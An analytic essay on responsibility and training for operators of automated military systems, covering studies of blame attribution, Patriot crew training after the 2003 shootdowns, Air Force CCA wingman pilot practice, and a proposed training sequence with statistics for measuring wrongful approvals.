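*The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022) describes the opposite mistake. A destroyer's automated defences assess an approaching allied fighter as harmless, but the captain believes it is attacking and shoots it down. The captain had better information than the F-22 pilot and is easier to blame. But it is unfair to tell operators to trust the machine in one case and doubt it in the other unless they have a way to tell the cases apart.

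### How people actually assign blame

Officers on a disciplinary board, jurors and journalists may not apply these conditions carefully. Most studies of how people assign blame used civilian participants, and many were about cars, so they are only a rough guide to what a military board would do.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) surveyed 34 fire-service personnel. Eighteen (53%) named the crew aboard the ambulance as primarily responsible in both driving conditions, although 19 of the 34 expressed distrust or anxiety about current systems. Professionals can apparently doubt a machine and still expect its crew to take the blame. The sample is small, however, and an ambulance crew can see the road, while operators of fighters or missile defences may not be able to see what their system is responding to.

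People do not consistently blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human one when both had made mistakes. It also cites an experiment in which people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers.

How people assign blame may depend partly on how the work is divided. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided by itself to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking, human or AI. If people judge weapon use the same way, a pilot who gives a broad order may receive less blame than one who approves a particular target.

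Advice can also make it less clear whose decision it was. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked with a human or robot adviser for three months, then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. Thirty changed their answer after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, with almost the same proportion doing so for robots (49%) and humans (48%). When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. The cadets were free to ignore the advice, so the advice does not excuse them, but a final human decision may be less independent than it looks in a log.

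Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's scenario on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In their version, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Each participant read about either an experienced human pilot or an AI pilot.

People held the human pilot more responsible than the AI, by between 0.62 standard deviations in the United States and 1.22 in Germany. But they were still willing to blame the AI, whose average rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall. They also held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending the human, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average rating for pilot and general together did not differ significantly between the human and AI versions.

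When a machine takes the pilot's place, people seem to want roughly the same amount of blame but to distribute it differently. This is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders to answer for their weapons, but less so for anyone who thinks blaming software makes no sense, because a military or manufacturer could use people's willingness to blame software to deflect attention from the humans involved. However, the scenario involved a deliberate war crime and had no operator approving the attack, so it does not show how people would divide blame between a wingman's pilot and the commander.

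An operator may also be blamed for holding fire. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes an experiment about a strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. People blamed a human drone pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision. A pilot with 8 seconds to judge a label could reasonably fear blame for refusing to fire.

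How responsible people feel can depend on their place in the chain of command. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, about 40 participants rated how responsible they felt for the outcome of orders they gave or passed on. Their ratings averaged 82% when commanding a robot, 81% when commanding a human, and 56% when passing on orders to another person. A wingman's pilot might feel like a commander when choosing a target, but more like an intermediary when tapping "approve" on a proposal from the software. If so, pilots could feel least responsible for the decisions the Air Force relies on them to make.

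In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes caused by human or machine drivers. They blamed the machines more, and blamed both kinds of driver more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones. It is fair to blame an operator more for a mistake in a simple situation if the situation really was simple, but an 8-second decision can look much simpler in hindsight than it was.

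## Training pilots and missile-defence crews

Operators are hard to blame for trusting a wrong label if nobody taught them that labels could be wrong. Besides the controls, which are easier to learn, a pilot or a Patriot crew needs a rough idea of how the software reaches a label or a proposal, because that suggests where it will fail. A crew that knows Patriot sorts objects partly by how they fly can work out that a descending jet might look like a missile.

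Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, recommend teaching crews how often the system is right, why it goes wrong and when mistakes are more likely, so that crews trust it in some situations and doubt it in others. They cite experiments in which people coped with imperfect automation when warned what kind of mistakes to expect, although automation that was right less than about 75% of the time was worse than none. They were not sure that even well-prepared crews could adjust their trust this finely in a real engagement.

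Operators also have to learn to act on their doubts. Checking a system mostly means doing a few things quickly, such as sending an IFF query, calling up a flight history or withholding approval. Challenging a colleague, especially a senior one, is harder, as the Gettysburg investigation found. Airlines teach crews to do this through crew resource management, which trains them to use all the people and information available. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same principles with air traffic controllers, and Hawley and colleagues suggest similar training for missile crews.

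Operators should know what they will have to answer for. A pilot needs to know whether an approval covers one track or every enemy in a block of sky, and when it expires. A tactical director needs to know what "ready" means when the batteries are in automatic mode. *A Rulebook for Surprises*, written by a test pilot for War on the Rocks, argues that official guidance should set out operators' responsibility for an autonomous aircraft as conditions change, because otherwise operators will have no reason to trust the aircraft or take responsibility for it.

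### Why more automation can mean more training

To overrule a complex system correctly, an operator has to understand both the air battle and how the system handles it, whereas the operator of a simpler weapon mainly had to understand the battle. Buyers often expect automation to reduce the skill a job needs, which Hawley calls one of the most common myths about automation.

Automation also removes the easy cases on which beginners used to practise. With a manual system, a trainee starts with one slow aircraft and works up to a crowded sky. With Patriot in automatic mode, the trainee watches the system do everything until they have to overrule it. Hawley and colleagues ask whether crews should first learn to sort tracks with less help from the computer, but leave the question to further research. Fighter pilots have an advantage because they learn to fly and fight before they get a wingman.

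Some automation makes a job easier to learn. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants directing a wingman to feel like using a smartphone. This would save pilots time and is worth doing, but a pilot who quickly learns to use an approval button may still not know when to refuse.

Patriot's upgrades increased the need for training. Hawley reports that in 2006 the Army tested new software, designed partly to fix problems from the 2003 war, and its evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use it than the Army's standard provided. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley quotes the Pentagon's test director saying much the same about a Patriot test. The Army also added a setting called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby launchers and requires an operator to consent to each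 engagement. This was a sensible simplification, but Hawley's team was mildly surprised that such design changes kept creating new procedures for crews to learn.

### Patriot training after the 2003 losses

The Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". In a drill, a crew repeats a fixed sequence of actions until it is automatic, which suits tasks such as setting up a launcher. But in an air battle, the right next step might be to query a track, call another unit or wait. Hawley and colleagues point out that a trainee could pass every task and still be "clueless" about fighting the battle.

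The Defense Science Board wanted crews to train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned that copying the incidents of 2003 into the simulator would not be enough. After a few repetitions, a jet mislabelled as an anti-radiation missile becomes a routine case with a known answer. Instructors therefore need to vary the fault. One week, two tracks might swap identities as they cross, and the next, data from another radar might contradict the battery's own.

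Scenarios also become less useful after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise them and start acting on what they know will happen. Trainees need to make mistakes, but the Army's cautious "crawl, walk, run" method tends to prevent this. A crew probably learns more from shooting down a simulated friendly jet and then hearing exactly why it happened than from only being told not to.

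The Army Research Laboratory recommended "deliberate practice", in which an expert watches the trainee closely, explains why each decision was good or bad, and has the trainee repeat the weak parts. Much of the training that Hawley and colleagues saw in Patriot units was closer to free play, with crews running through a scenario under little supervision.

The laboratory and the Army's air-defence school built a demonstration course with training equipment, trial lessons and experienced operators as instructors, and tried it on soldiers from a working Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results for both the training's effectiveness and its reception, but it gives no figures, and the laboratory evaluated its own course. Units could later get the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. One likely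 reason is that a unit can buy a simulator, but the experts it would need as instructors are also needed on shift.

The 2006 software test showed the risk of measuring training by events completed rather than skills gained. The crews completed their scheduled training events but did not meet the performance goals those events were meant to achieve. Hawley's team warned about this before the test, and friendly-fire errors then occurred during it.

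By 2017, Hawley could list some real improvements. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added checks to the process for approving a shot. Its courses covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught trainees how to question a track's label. But the courses were not much longer, and most of the new material had been tacked on to an old curriculum. Crews still left their posts before becoming fully proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

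That last finding is the most worrying because it suggests that crews had learned to handle the faults they had met in training but not unfamiliar ones. Hawley does not separate the crews' contribution to these incidents from the software's, so better training might have prevented only some of them.

### Experience and rotation

Patriot crews qualified much faster than people in comparable jobs when Hawley and colleagues compared them in 2006.

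| Job | Time to qualify | How the time was spent |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months on a course, then as little as 4 in a unit |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months | 19 weeks on a course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with unit experience, including officer training |
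| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years as an apprentice |

Research on expertise suggests that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. At that pace, eight months provides about 1,700 hours, or a third of the practice needed. The 5,000-hour figure is a rule of thumb for complex work in general and was not measured in missile crews.

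Israel's crews also took periodic practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. Hawley and colleagues did not claim that Israel had found the right length of training, and they did not compare the two armies' error rates. The comparison therefore shows how little time the US Army allowed for training, but not how many mistakes a longer course would prevent.

A longer course is less useful if people leave soon after it. Hawley described staffing in Patriot units as very turbulent, partly because of two wars and partly because the Army routinely moves soldiers between jobs. If operators need two years to become experts and change jobs after three, about a third of them will be experts at any time, assuming steady turnover. If they stay for five years, the share rises to 60% without any change to the course.

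The Army already has a career path of this kind for many of its helicopter pilots, who serve as warrant officers. These specialists can spend their whole career flying, while other officers move on to staff work and command. Hawley and colleagues argue that missile-defence operators have an equally demanding job and should have a similar career path. The Army would then be less free to move these soldiers to wherever it was short of people.

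### Patriot crews in 2026

Shortages are currently a serious problem. Task & Purpose's *The Army is creating a new job for air defense soldiers* says air-defence units are among the Army's most overworked and their soldiers among its most often deployed. In August 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* said the units were in the largest air and missile defence fight in American history. The Army does not appear to have published current figures for Patriot crews' staffing or training hours, so it is unclear how much has changed since Hawley wrote in 2017.

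Heavy fighting gives crews experience that no simulator can match, but a long run of correct missile warnings may make them trust later warnings too much, as happened after the 1991 Gulf War. Frequent deployments probably leave less time for the supervised practice that could correct this.

The Army's main recent change is a new job, 14W, for about 300 soldiers who will work on both Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. The Army was due to start recruiting new soldiers for it in October 2026. Military Times' *Army consolidates air and missile defense roles into new MOS* (2026) reported that the job would merge the two existing specialties, 14E and 14T. But Colonel Angela Chipman, an Army personnel official, told Task & Purpose that both would continue and would shrink only slightly, and her direct statement is probably more reliable.

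More people should ease the strain, but the new job's effect on expertise is less clear. Chipman compared the job to a "Swiss Army knife". A soldier who has to operate and repair two missile systems has less time to learn the air battle on either, and in 2006 maintenance already took up more than half of the Patriot operators' course. But the job's official title is "repairer", and if the new soldiers mostly do repairs, the existing operators could spend more time at the console. Someone who knows how a radar breaks down may also be quicker to suspect a false track.

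Setting up equipment is still an important part of the work. In July 2026 a Patriot battery at Fort Hood in Texas practised positioning launchers and connecting cables at a new site, according to the 69th Air Defense Artillery Brigade's *Delta Battery conducts site establishment during operational readiness exercise* (2026). Drills suit this kind of task well, and one exercise does not show that the battery neglected the air battle. But a battery could easily learn to set up very quickly and still go months without facing a misleading track.

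### What wingman pilots practise now

Training for wingman pilots is at a much earlier stage. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reported that in April 2026 members of Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen's Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers and test pilots, ran an exercise with a Fury from start to finish.

At Creech Air Force Base in July, the unit practised refuelling the Fury, loading it with inert missiles and relaunching it. The Fury also flew alongside crewed aircraft and took part in simulated scenarios, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The Air Force's operational testers collected data, and Dutch personnel attended.

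Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two Vengeances and two Furies had flown to Florida for Emerald Flag by 3 December. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the unit's director of operations, had said in September that Emerald Flag would be a small first attempt at working with crewed fighters in a larger force. He hoped to build trust in the aircraft and to check basics such as whether the "target" button works.

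The unit tries to build trust through repetition, or "sets and reps". Cantwell reports that pilots at first wanted as much information and detailed control as possible, but asked for less as they gained confidence, especially in simulators. They may have learned which information mattered, or they may have stopped checking. The Air Force could test this by planting wrong proposals and seeing whether pilots with the simpler display catch as many as before.

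The US Navy has used its Joint Simulation Environment, which surrounds real cockpit controls with a domed display, to let F-35 pilots direct several simulated CCAs from touchscreen tablets. Pilots can fly more missions there in a week than on outdoor ranges in a year, according to NAVAIR's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft hone tactics*. The Navy planned to add its E-2D radar aircraft to the simulation, which would help pilots practise avoiding misidentification, because the warning that a track is friendly may well come from a radar aircraft. The Navy did not publish how many CCAs each pilot directed or how many mistakes the pilots made.

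Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, also thinks simulators with people in the cockpits are the best way to learn, because they allow many more trials. C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026) quotes him as saying that pilots with CCAs were beating those without them and losing no crewed fighters. This is encouraging evidence for the tactics, but a pilot can win a simulated battle without having to notice a wrong label.

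Kendall also worries that the Air Force might use early setbacks in large exercises as an excuse to retreat from the programme. This concern is fair, and commanders have good reason to announce in advance that some exercises are meant to produce failures. Otherwise, people could take failures in a test of whether pilots catch bad proposals as evidence against the aircraft.

A simulator can include only the faults that someone thought to put in it. The simulated wingman may also behave better than the real one, particularly if the company that wrote the mission autonomy software also supplied the simulation of it. The Air Force could make the training more realistic by replaying recordings of unexpected behaviour in real flights, such as the wrong turn on an early test flight, and asking new pilots when they would have stepped in.

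### Proposals for wingman squadrons

Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of flying manuals for CCAs. The test pilot in War on the Rocks reviewed them and argues that operators still have no guidance on judging whether an aircraft that behaves unexpectedly is "smart or broken". If one corner of a patrol area closes, for example, a human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but the software might start cutting across the area to cover more ground, which could be a clever solution or a fault.

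The test pilot proposes a manual for supervising autonomous software on any type of aircraft. It would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, express the risk as a probability, and consider how much attention the operator can spare. Before a flight, someone would compare the conditions the software was likely to face with the conditions it had trained on.

This would improve on intuition, but the probabilities would need measuring again after each important software change. Pilots also can't consult a table of probabilities in a dogfight, so instructors would have to turn them into a few rules that pilots could practise. One rule might be to require a second source for any target proposed after jamming starts.

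Another proposal is to add software specialists to fighter squadrons. At a briefing in November 2022, Major General Scott Jobe wondered whether a squadron might need a data scientist, a coder and an intelligence specialist to improve an aircraft's behaviour between its morning and night flights. Major General Heather Pringle, who then led the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted people to "code in the morning, fly in the afternoon", according to TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say*.

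More than three years later, in February 2026, Jensen described early work on "autonomous fighter squadrons". The Air Force had not yet decided which existing specialists could staff them or which jobs might need new training courses.

A coder in the squadron could explain a change to the pilots in person, which is much better than a notice from a distant contractor. But a same-day change may reach the aircraft before anyone has tested it properly. It can also make the pilots' experience out of date. A pilot who has learned to distrust the wingman's labels at long range might keep refusing good proposals after the fix, or miss a new fault at short range. Pilots should therefore have a briefing and a few simulator runs after each change to how the software identifies targets, before they next fly.

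Heather Penney, the former F-16 pilot, made broader recommendations in a paper for the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank. She wanted the Air Force to involve operators early in development, keep their workload manageable, and make sure they could depend on the aircraft and control it in a chaotic battle, C4ISRNET reported. She said the people who would use CCAs were mostly being left out of their development at the time. The Experimental Operations Unit has since partly corrected this.

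Penney also expected CCAs to need more than one method of control, such as voice and a tablet, so that a pilot could switch if one failed. This is sensible, but it adds to the training, because a backup may not help much in an emergency if the pilot has not used it for six months. She opposed letting a second operator share control of a fighter's wingmen, since the pilot and the operator might give contradictory orders. If the Air Force adopts handovers between pilots and command centres anyway, both sides will need to practise them together.

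### A training sequence for both jobs

Neither the Army nor the Air Force has published a complete training sequence for handling wrong labels. The sequence below is a possible design based largely on Hawley and colleagues' advice. A trainee would repeat each stage with different scenarios and move on after reaching a set standard, not after a fixed number of days.

| Stage | Pilot with two wingmen | Patriot crew | What to measure |
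|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Send both wingmen on patrol and judge their proposals while flying | Identify aircraft and missiles, first in semi-automatic mode and then in automatic mode | Wrongful refusals, time per decision |
| Known fault | The instructor warns that one wingman often mislabels jets at long range | The instructor warns that descending jets may look like missiles | Wrongful approvals, whether the trainee made the right check |
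| Unannounced fault | Two tracks cross and swap after the pilot approves an attack on one | Interference creates a missile track that no other radar can see | Time to notice, share of faults never noticed |
| Lost communications | The link to a wingman fails just before a planned attack | The battery loses contact with its battalion as a track approaches | Actions outside the trainee's authority, time to find another way to communicate |
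| Friendly track labelled hostile | A fighter with broken IFF returns, and a controller mentions it on a busy radio | A jet with broken IFF returns along a published route | Wrongful approvals, time from first doubt to spoken challenge |
| Debrief | The pilot gives an account, then compares it with the log | Each crew member gives a separate account, then they compare them with the log | Share of the important information that the trainee noticed |

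Training in this order lets trainees learn what normal operation looks like before they have to spot something abnormal. Once the unannounced faults begin, many sessions should contain no fault, because trainees will wait for one if it comes in every session.

In some runs, the jet with no IFF reply on the return route should be an enemy using the route as cover. If the jet were always friendly, trainees would get a perfect score by refusing every attack on that route, and would learn to do so.

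A wrongful approval permits an attack on something the operator should have spared, and a wrongful refusal blocks an attack that should have gone ahead. Instructors should report both as rates. If a pilot sees eight wrong proposals and approves two, the wrongful approval rate is 25%, however many correct proposals there were. In automatic mode the crew does not approve shots, so instructors should count the wrong shots that the crew failed to stop.

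Time to notice runs from when the first useful evidence reaches the operator. The average can mislead if instructors include only the faults that someone noticed. Suppose a crew notices five of ten faults, after an average of four seconds. That average sounds excellent, but it leaves out the five faults the crew never noticed. It is better to report that the crew noticed 50% of the faults in time to act.

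When communications fail, the right action depends on the rules. A Patriot crew that may fire only in self-defence should not attack a distant track just because the radio is dead, and a pilot should know whether a wingman will break off if its link fails. This stage will also expose gaps in the rules. If three instructors disagree about what the pilot should have done, the Air Force needs to settle the rule before it marks the pilot down.

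### Comparing the operator's account with the log

To limit hindsight bias, the debrief should start with what the operator remembers, before anyone reveals whether the target was friendly. For example, a pilot who has just approved an attack on a friendly fighter in the simulator would describe the decision before learning that the fighter was friendly.

| Time | What the log shows | What the pilot said before seeing it |
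|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The tablet labels a track "hostile" and proposes an attack | Saw the label |
| 5 seconds | A controller warns that a friendly jet with broken IFF is returning | Heard a call but did not catch the words |
| 8 seconds | The tablet offers the track's history, one tap away | Did not open it |
| 12 seconds | The pilot approves the attack | Thought that nothing contradicted the label |

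From the log alone, the pilot seems to have ignored a clear warning for seven seconds. The pilot's account suggests a different problem, which the instructor can check by playing back the cockpit audio. If another call covered the warning, the pilot should practise asking for a repeat before approving anything, and the controller should practise confirming that the pilot has understood. If the audio was clear, the pilot may have been too busy with the tablet to listen, in which case the pilot needs either fewer wingmen or more practice at dividing attention.

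Instructors who take separate accounts from each member of a Patriot crew can discover a doubt that nobody voiced. For example, the tactical control assistant may have noticed that a track was following the return route but assumed that the officer knew. Both need to practise saying such things aloud, and the officer also needs to practise asking what others have noticed. Teaching them to read a flight history would not solve this problem.

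Pilots may be able to find out what the wingman did by questioning ARCADE, an AI debriefing tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that analyses flight data and pre-mission information. The laboratory delivered a prototype to the Experimental Operations Unit in early July for user testing, and hopes the whole Air Force will eventually use it for training and debriefing. Pilots could find most of the answers in the raw data, but a debrief may involve dozens of questions, so ARCADE could save a lot of time.

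ARCADE could give a convincing but false reason for what the wingman did. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, acknowledges that hallucinations and bias affect it as they do other language models. A pilot who accepted a false explanation could start the next flight with a wrong idea of the wingman. ARCADE should therefore cite the data behind each answer, and instructors should sometimes ask it about events whose cause they already know. Its account of the wingman also cannot replace the pilot's own account of what they saw and heard.

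### Why a pass rate on routine drills says little

Suppose two crews each judge 200 proposed attacks, of which 198 are correct and two would hit friendly aircraft. Crew A approves everything. Crew B rejects both wrong proposals but also four correct ones.

Crew A: 198 / 200 = 99% correct

Crew B: 196 / 200 = 98% correct

Crew A has the better overall pass rate, so any overall pass mark that fails Crew A would also fail Crew B. Only separate rates show that Crew A approved every attack on a friendly aircraft, a wrongful approval rate of 100%, while Crew B approved none.

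Many routine drills would not include even one wrong label. If the system mislabels one track in 1,000, the chance that a drill with 200 tracks contains at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.999^200 = about 18%

In the other 82% of drills, a crew can get a perfect score without checking anything. High reliability percentages can also make a system sound safer than it is. An air traffic manager told Hawley and colleagues that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

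Instructors therefore have to plant many faults. To be 95% confident that a crew misses fewer than one wrong label in 20, they would have to see the crew catch 59 in a row, because a crew that misses exactly one in 20 has only about a 5% chance of doing so. If each scenario contains one fault and loses its value after three uses, they need at least 20 different scenarios.

The faults also have to be rare enough to surprise people. If one decision in 50 involves a fault, a test with 59 faults requires 2,950 decisions, or about 98 hours at two minutes each. Crews could complete that in a simulator over several months. At one fault in every 1,000 decisions, which may be closer to real service, the same test would take nearly 2,000 hours, more than any training programme could give every crew.

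Combining results across crews is cheaper. If 20 crews each face three unannounced faults, the Army gets 60 results and a fair idea of how well its training works on average. It would still know little about any one crew, because a crew that misses half of all faults has a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. Commanders should therefore be careful about using such a short test to clear a crew for automatic mode, or to argue after a shootdown that the crew's training was adequate.

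Crews that learn to doubt more labels may approve fewer wrongful shots but also refuse more shots at real missiles. As in the false-alarm example for Patriot, whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the air. Instructors should therefore test crews in both quiet and busy skies, and tell them before each shift which to expect.
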